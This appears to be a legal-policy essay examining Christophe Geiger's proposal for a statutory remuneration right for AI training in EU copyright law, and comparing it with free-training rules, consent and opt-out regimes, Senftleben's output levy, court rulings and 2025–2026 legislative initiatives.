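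### A regulator for the rate

In a footnote to the *IIC* article, Geiger suggests that a new EU copyright institution could monitor the payments. He and Natasha Mangal had proposed such a body in *Regulating Creativity Online* (2022). In *Towards an Independent EU Regulator for Copyright Issues of Generative AI* (2024), Geiger and Iaia considered whether the AI Office, which the European Commission set up to implement the AI Act, could take on part of this work. The Office provides the template for the training summaries, makes recommendations and monitors compliance. Geiger and Iaia argue for a wider European structure to coordinate the authorities the EU has created under its recent digital laws.

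Geiger was more specific about the regulator's role in his article for CEPA. Regulators could set the payment themselves, or AI developers and copyright holders could negotiate it and a regulator would mediate if they failed to agree. An independent EU authority would also check that creators received a fair share. National authorities could do this if the EU did not create one, though Geiger thinks this would work less well.

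Mediation alone would probably not be enough. Under a statutory exception, developers could keep training during the talks, and authors could not withhold their works to put pressure on them. Developers would therefore have an incentive to delay. The regulator would need the power to impose a rate, or at least to order interim payments.

Bruegel, an economic think tank in Brussels, cites Geiger and Iaia when it objects that collective licensing replaces individual prices with a single price set by intermediaries. The objection also applies to a statutory rate. Geiger could allow different rates for different kinds of work, but two novelists would still be paid on the same terms even if one could have negotiated far more. For most authors this loss is theoretical, since no AI company would negotiate with them individually.

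### From authors to performers

In their 2025 article, Geiger and colleagues extend the proposal to performers, such as singers and actors. They argue that performers, like authors, contribute creatively and have little bargaining power. Publishers and producers would still get nothing, because their claim depends on investment.

Geiger would exclude publishers from the payments, which EU law allows. In 2015 the Court of Justice ruled in *Reprobel* that member states could not give publishers part of the compensation for copying unless authors benefited from that part at least indirectly. Article 16 of the CDSM Directive later allowed member states to let publishers share such income, but did not require them to.

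The 2025 article also changes the purpose of the payment. Compensation for private copying makes up for harm, whereas Geiger wants to reward authors for having created the work. A poet, for example, would not have to show that a chatbot had reduced her sales. But the rate would be harder to calculate, because harm would no longer limit it.

Payments could instead depend on an AI company's revenue. Geiger and colleagues discuss a Romanian dispute over what radio stations pay for playing records, which the Court of Justice decided in July 2025. The court held that EU law does not require a minimum flat fee, and it accepted in principle that payments could depend on a station's revenue alone. A similar rule for AI would protect start-ups with no revenue yet. However, a large company could give its model away to attract customers to its other products, and authors would then receive little unless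 the law also counted revenue from those products.

### The three-step test and the Schoolbook decision

A new exception also has to pass the three-step test in the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. Under this test, countries may allow copying without permission only in certain special cases, and the copying must not conflict with the work's normal exploitation or unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests.

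Geiger defended paid exceptions against this test in a 2025 book chapter with Franciska Schönherr and Bernd Justin Jütte. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Limitation-Based Remuneration Rights* (2025) presents their argument that normal exploitation need not include the power to refuse, especially where authors could hardly exercise it. They add that an author who is paid still earns money from the work.

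This departs from the traditional reading. The countries that drafted the test in 1967 considered payment only at the third step, as a way of making the harm to authors reasonable. A use that conflicted with normal exploitation failed whether or not anyone paid. The argument that licensing is impracticable is also weaker now for large catalogues, since OpenAI has made licensing deals with the *Financial Times*, News Corp and Shutterstock, as Geiger's slides mention. It remains convincing for the millions of illustrators and bloggers whom no developer could contact individually. An exception limited to works like theirs would be easier to defend, but Geiger wants one that covers the large catalogues too.

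Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* raises another problem with proposals like Geiger and Iaia's. A licence covering almost any work a developer might use is hard to describe as a special case, even if its purpose is narrow. Geiger could reply that private copying also covers almost every work, but a private copy serves one household, while a commercial model may serve millions of customers.

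The chapter offers extended collective licensing as a fallback. A collecting society negotiates a licence that also covers authors who are not its members, unless they opt out. The chapter argues that the three-step test does not apply to this kind of licensing because it is technically not an exception. Extended collective licensing would be easier to reconcile with the treaty, but it would bring back an opt-out.

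Geiger supports the principle of payment with the German Federal Constitutional Court's Schoolbook decision of July 7, 1971. The law at issue let publishers include protected works in schoolbooks without asking or paying the authors. The court accepted that authors could lose the power to refuse, which was enough to satisfy the public's interest in access, but not that they also had to provide their works for free. Geiger concludes that the German constitution protects payment more strongly than the power to refuse, and that legislators may deny authors payment only in the rarest cases.

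The decision supports Geiger's view of what should happen when a legislature has a good reason to take away the author's veto. It gives less support to the claim that AI training is such a reason. The German court weighed authors' rights against the education of schoolchildren, and a company that sells a music generator would have to show that the public has a comparable interest in its product.

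## Rival rules for training and what legislators have done

The main alternatives to Geiger's paid exception are to allow training without payment, to let copyright owners keep the power to refuse, and to charge AI companies when they sell the finished system.

### Free training in Japan and the United States

Supporters of free training argue that a model picks up patterns from a novel without showing the novel to any reader. Copyright doesn't cover style or facts, and a writer who learns technique from other people's books owes their authors nothing. Free training also needs no collecting society, which is a real saving if each author would receive only a few euros a year.

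Article 30-4 of Japan's Copyright Act, adopted in 2018, follows this reasoning. It allows uses whose purpose is not to enjoy the ideas or emotions expressed in the work, such as analysing a novel's sentences with software instead of reading it. Geiger reports that in 2023 the Japanese government interpreted the article as letting developers use any data for profit, even data from illegal sites.

Japan's rule is now somewhat narrower than Geiger describes. It excludes uses that would unreasonably harm the copyright owner, and in March 2024 the country's Agency for Cultural Affairs explained that the rule does not cover training meant to reproduce the creative expression of the training works. A developer who trains a model on one illustrator's drawings to get close copies of them would therefore need the illustrator's permission.

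American courts decide whether copying is "fair use" by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user copied and the effect on the market. When Geiger wrote, several American scholars expected training to qualify, mainly because an appeals court ruled in 2015 that Google could scan whole books for its search service. Geiger was less sure. He expected the market factor to make fair use harder to establish, because generative AI, unlike Google's service, can produce works that compete with those of human authors.

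In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco issued the first major American rulings on training generative AI. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training the company's Claude models on books was fair use, and so was scanning printed books it had bought. But he held that fair use did not cover the permanent library of pirated books that Anthropic had built. The company later agreed to pay USD 1.5 billion to settle the case, about USD 3,000 per book.

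Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but only because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their market. He thought that training without permission would be unlawful in many cases, since a model can flood the market with competing works. Alsup had rejected this argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well will produce more competing books.

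In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*, a federal judge in Delaware reached the opposite result in February 2025, rejecting the fair use defence of Ross Intelligence, which had used summaries from Thomson Reuters' legal database to build a rival search tool. Ross appealed. The case is less relevant to disputes over novels and songs, because the tool was not generative and competed directly with the database it was trained on.

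Geiger therefore identified the factor that would divide the judges. But he was too quick to treat an early ruling in *Andersen v. Stability AI* as a sign that the lawsuits would fail. In 2024, after the artists had rewritten their complaint, the same judge let their main copyright claims proceed.

The Anthropic settlement is a poor guide to what authors could earn from training, because the company paid for pirating books. Under Alsup's reasoning, a developer that buys one copy of a novel can train on it and owe the novelist nothing more.

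Geiger defends payment for training on economic as well as human rights grounds. He argues that if American courts rejected fair use, European developers would have an advantage, because paying a statutory fee is easier than getting permission for every work. *Bartz* and *Kadrey* make such a rejection less likely, at least for developers who obtain their books lawfully. Geiger also recognises that free training elsewhere would put European developers at a disadvantage, and he suggests international rules through the World Intellectual Property Organization or the World Trade Organization. But the United States would have little reason to agree to a payment that its own companies do not owe at home.

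### The case for consent

The French bill of September 2023 would have given rightsholders control over training, assigned authorship of the output to the creators of the training works, and required a label listing all those creators' names. Geiger objects that the list could include millions of people and that start-ups could never clear all the rights.

Both objections are sound, but the bill is easier to criticize than other consent rules would be. A legislature could require consent for training without changing who owns the output. It could also let collecting societies give that consent for their members, which would reduce the number of negotiations.

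Like publishers and record labels, European authors' and performers' organisations want consent. Senftleben (2025), in *Win-Win*, cites their joint statement, titled "Transparency and Consent are Key to the Ethical Use of AI". Geiger's usual reply that the veto mostly helps the big rightsholders is harder to defend when authors themselves ask for it. He would have to persuade them that a guaranteed payment is worth more to them than a right they can seldom use.

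In September 2024 GEMA, the German collecting society for composers, lyricists and music publishers, presented a licence for generative AI and asked for 30% of a provider's net income. That was an opening demand, and a regulator is unlikely to set a rate that high. But GEMA could make the demand because a developer who refused to pay risked a lawsuit.

GEMA did sue, and on November 11, 2025 the Munich Regional Court largely ruled in its favour in *GEMA v. OpenAI*. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in answer to simple prompts. The court concluded that the underlying models had memorised the lyrics and so contained copies of them. In its view, the TDM exception covers copying a text to analyse it, but not keeping the text inside the model. The court also found that the chatbot's answers infringed copyright, and it held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for them.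 The judgment was open to appeal.

The ruling also exposes a gap in Geiger's scheme, because he does not say whether his paid exception would cover copies that a model has memorised. If the exception excluded them, a developer could pay for the training and still be sued over the model itself. Covering them would require authors to give up more than the power to prevent a temporary copy, so the payment should be higher.

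### Keeping the opt-out

The EU's current rule is a compromise between free training and consent. Biga (2026) defends it in *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief for the Lisbon Council, a Brussels think tank. Meta, which trains its own AI models and was the defendant in *Kadrey*, helped pay for the research.

Biga, who teaches at the Krakow University of Economics, accepts that legislators cannot give developers and owners everything they want, because easier access to data means smaller direct benefits for its owners. He considers the opt-out a balanced trade-off but concedes that it works only if developers can recognise an objection. He therefore wants standard machine-readable reservations. He adds that copyright still applies to a model's output.

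Standard reservations would address Geiger's complaint that nobody knows what counts as a valid opt-out. They would also help an illustrator who still owns her drawings and wants no part in AI, a choice Geiger's scheme would override. But a better opt-out would not pay anyone who doesn't use it, and Biga's point about output does not help a singer whose records compete with new songs in her style.

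The Court of Justice of the EU may soon settle whether the opt-out rule covers generative AI. In *Like Company v. Google*, a Hungarian operator of news websites complains that Google used its articles to train the models behind the Gemini chatbot, and that Gemini reproduced them in its answers. Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General advising the Court on the case, delivered his opinion on November 3, 2026.

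Szpunar recommends that the Court of Justice of the European Union not answer the questions about training. According to the Court's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026), he found no evidence that Google had trained Gemini on the company's articles. Training also falls outside the press publishers' right, which covers only the "online use" of a press publication. He analyses the questions anyway, but warns in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited* (Szpunar, 2026) that some of his views on such hypothetical matters are provisional.

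In his view, training does involve copying, but the TDM exception generally permits it. Cornelißen (2026) sets out the conditions in *EuGH-Gutachten*. Developers may not take works from obviously illegal sources, such as pirate sites, or get around technical barriers. They must respect machine-readable opt-outs, including robots.txt, the file that specifies what automated visitors may collect from a website. Even a reservation in a site's terms of use could be enough if current software can reliably interpret it.

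Szpunar also concludes that the three-step test does not require a narrower reading, because he thinks training passes all three steps. Other lawyers had read the law more strictly. The IPKat's *TDM exceptions (not just the three-step test)* (2025) argues that the exceptions do not allow all unlicensed AI development. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Training Data, Market Dilution, and the Elephant in the Room* finds the test more constraining than most people in the debate admit.

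Much of this disagreement concerns "market dilution", the flood of competing works that worried Judge Chhabria. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are the European TDM Exceptions Applicable to GenAI Training?* points out that authors would not automatically gain if dilution counted as a conflict with normal exploitation, because developers would lose the exception and might then train on open-access material without paying anyone.

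An Advocate General's opinion does not bind the Court. The judges had only begun to deliberate in November, and Cornelißen reported no date for the judgment. If they adopt Szpunar's view of training, Geiger could no longer argue that developers need a new exception for legal certainty, though his complaint about pay would remain.

The opinion also offers Geiger limited help on the three-step test. Szpunar assessed an exception that lets copyright owners opt out. An exception that overrides their objections interferes more with their ability to sell licences, so Geiger would still have to show that payment makes up for that interference.

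### Senftleben's levy on output

Martin Senftleben agrees with Geiger that the opt-out would hold back European AI and that human authors need a new source of income. But he would leave training free and collect the money when a company offers the finished system to customers.

Senftleben (2023), in *Generative AI and Author Remuneration*, calls this an AI levy. A provider would pay a lump sum because its system produces texts, pictures or music that can replace human work. Collecting societies would manage the money, which could go into social and cultural funds that improve authors' living and working conditions.

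The levy needs a different justification from Geiger's payment, because most AI output copies no protected part of any particular work. Senftleben bases it on the theory of the *domaine public payant*, or paying public domain. Under this theory, people who exploit material that copyright leaves free, such as the works of long-dead authors, should contribute something to living authors. The provider of an AI system that imitates common styles and forms could owe such a contribution even when the output infringes nobody's copyright.

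A developer that trains a music generator only on songs whose copyright has expired would owe nothing under Geiger's remuneration right, which charges for the use of protected works. It would still have to pay Senftleben's levy, which is based on competition, because the generator's songs could take work away from living composers.

The levy's main advantage is that it would apply to systems offered in the EU wherever they were trained. Copyright is territorial, so a European payment for training would normally apply only to copying in Europe. Two companies might each earn EUR 50 million a year from European subscribers, one with a model trained in Paris and the other with a model trained in Texas. A 2% charge on that revenue for training in the EU would cost the first company EUR 1 million and the second nothing. A 2% levy on systems offered in the EU would cost each of them EUR 1 million.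 In a review for Jotwell, a website where academics recommend legal scholarship, Geiger quotes Senftleben's claim that the levy therefore "avoids the risk of disadvantages for EU high-tech industries".

It would also be simpler to run, because nobody would have to find out which works a developer had copied. Senftleben argues that developers could train without checking opt-outs, listing their sources or paying in advance. He thinks the AI Act's upfront duties are likely to impede or even thwart innovation.

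The levy has its own difficulties. Legislators would have to decide which output replaces human work, and the case for a levy is much weaker for a chatbot that drafts office emails than for one that writes songs. Providers could pass the cost on to customers, including artists who use AI as a tool. The levy is also harder to base on authors' human right in their own works if the money goes into social funds.

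Geiger called Senftleben's proposal "very inspiring" in the review, and he agrees with its outcome in the *IIC* article. But he prefers charging for training, and gives three reasons in a footnote.

His first reason is legal certainty. A paid exception would make it clear to developers that training is lawful, while a levy on output would leave that for the courts to decide. A levy alone would leave it unsettled, but Senftleben also wants to remove the copyright obstacles to training, and a law that did both would give developers the same certainty.

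Geiger also argues that payment for training fits the European tradition of remunerated exceptions, which has settled rules on how collecting societies distribute the money. He has a point about distribution, because those rules are meant to pay authors for the use of their works, whereas Senftleben's funds would support authors more generally. But the way money is collected under that tradition supports Senftleben's proposal at least as much, since the private copying levy is also a charge on sales.

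Finally, Geiger doubts that a paid public domain would win political support. Defenders of the public domain may want authors to earn more, but they will dislike a fee for using what should be free. This is probably a sound objection to the theory, but it is a weaker one to the levy, because a legislature could justify the charge by the harm to authors' incomes instead.

None of the three answers the point about training abroad. According to Senftleben, the AI Act keeps AI systems off the EU market if their developers ignored EU opt-outs, even when the training took place elsewhere. Geiger could have adapted this rule by proposing a law that makes payment for training a condition of selling in the EU. This would be the best fix for his scheme, although developers would then pay at nearly the same stage as under Senftleben's.

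### How far lawmakers have moved

In July 2025 the European Parliament published a study of generative AI and copyright that it had commissioned from the law professor Nicola Lucchi. Like Geiger, Lucchi concluded that the TDM exceptions fit generative AI badly and that authors deserve fair pay. But Lucchi recommended harmonised opt-outs and equitable licensing, which are less similar to what Geiger proposes.

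The Parliament's resolution of March 10, 2026 departs from his scheme more clearly. The Parliament demanded transparency and fair remuneration, but rejected a global licence that would let providers train in exchange for a flat-rate payment. Geiger's proposal differs from that licence in that its rates could vary by sector, but it has the same basic design, because developers would pay a set price and owners could not refuse. The resolution does not bind the European Commission, which has to propose any new EU law.

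In autumn 2026 the Commission consulted on copyright reform. Open Future's *Sharing the Value of AI training* (2026) quotes the Commission's aim to "improve the conditions for creators' remuneration" while making it easier for AI providers to access protected works. Geiger has the same two aims, but the Commission had not adopted his way of achieving them.

On November 10, Open Future, a digital policy organisation, sent the Commission a proposal much closer to Geiger's. Companies that sell access to AI models in the EU would pay a percentage of their EU revenue into a single fund, wherever they had trained the models. In return, copyright owners could no longer opt publicly available works out of training. Authors could not waive their claim to payment, and collecting societies would have to manage it.

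Like Geiger's, this proposal replaces the right to refuse training with payment, and it reaches foreign providers in the way Senftleben suggests. It differs from Geiger's on who gets paid. Rightsholders would share in the fund, with a guaranteed part for authors and performers, and a fixed share would go to bodies such as libraries, archives and public broadcasters. Rightsholders could still keep works out of training by putting them behind a paywall, which would suit a newspaper better than an illustrator who needs clients to see her drawings.

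Open Future, which consulted the French AI developer Mistral, traces the proposal to its own earlier paper and to Mistral's call for a content levy. The proposal's similarity to Geiger's scheme is therefore not evidence that he influenced it.

The German government prefers to charge for output. Cornelißen (2026), in *Bundesregierung will Vergütung für KI-Output*, reports that providers would pay when their systems generate content in the EU that competes with human work. The justice minister, Stefanie Hubig, said on November 9 that EU law would apply to such output wherever the provider had trained the model, and that payment should not depend on whether anyone can recognise a work in it. Her argument is almost the same as Senftleben's. The government had not published its paper when news agencies reported on it on November 27.

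*EU AI Tax Targets Publisher-Competing AI Output* (Mills, 2026) reports that Germany would keep the opt-out, with collective payments for owners who allow training and individually negotiated licences for those who opt out. But if providers owe money because their output competes with human work, it is unclear why authors who opt out should have to bargain for their share, since they suffer from that competition too.

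| | Geiger | Senftleben | German government | Open Future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What providers pay for | Commercial training on protected works | Offering systems whose output can replace human work | Generating competing content in the EU | Selling access to models in the EU |
| Models trained abroad | Not addressed | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Opt-out | Abolished | Not needed for training | Kept | Abolished for public content |
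| Who receives the money | Authors, and later performers | Funds that support authors | Authors and media companies | Authors, performers, rightsholders and public institutions |

Deutsche Wirtschafts Nachrichten's *Kommt ein EU-Vergütungsmodell?* is the source for including media companies in the German plan, which is another departure from Geiger.

Germany also sought allies. Euronews' *Germany and 10 other EU countries urge new copyright rules* (2026) reported that eleven governments backed a call for legislation on November 17. Hesse (2026) reports in *KI und Urheberrecht* that fifteen governments backed it by November 20, including France, Poland and Spain.

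A more specific call followed on December 3. Teraz.sk's *Trinásť krajín EÚ navrhuje, aby firmy vyvíjajúce AI platili umelcov* (2026) reports that thirteen countries asked the Commission to consider a statutory right to remuneration for creators whose works are used to develop AI. Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur* (2026) attributes the initiative to Germany. The call is closer to Geiger's proposal than Germany's own plan is, since it names creators as the recipients and ties payment to the use of their works.

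The thirteen governments asked the Commission only to consider such a right, and the reports do not mention abolishing the opt-out. If the EU added a payment right but kept the opt-out, developers would have to pay for the works they could use and still negotiate for the rest, unlike under Geiger's scheme.
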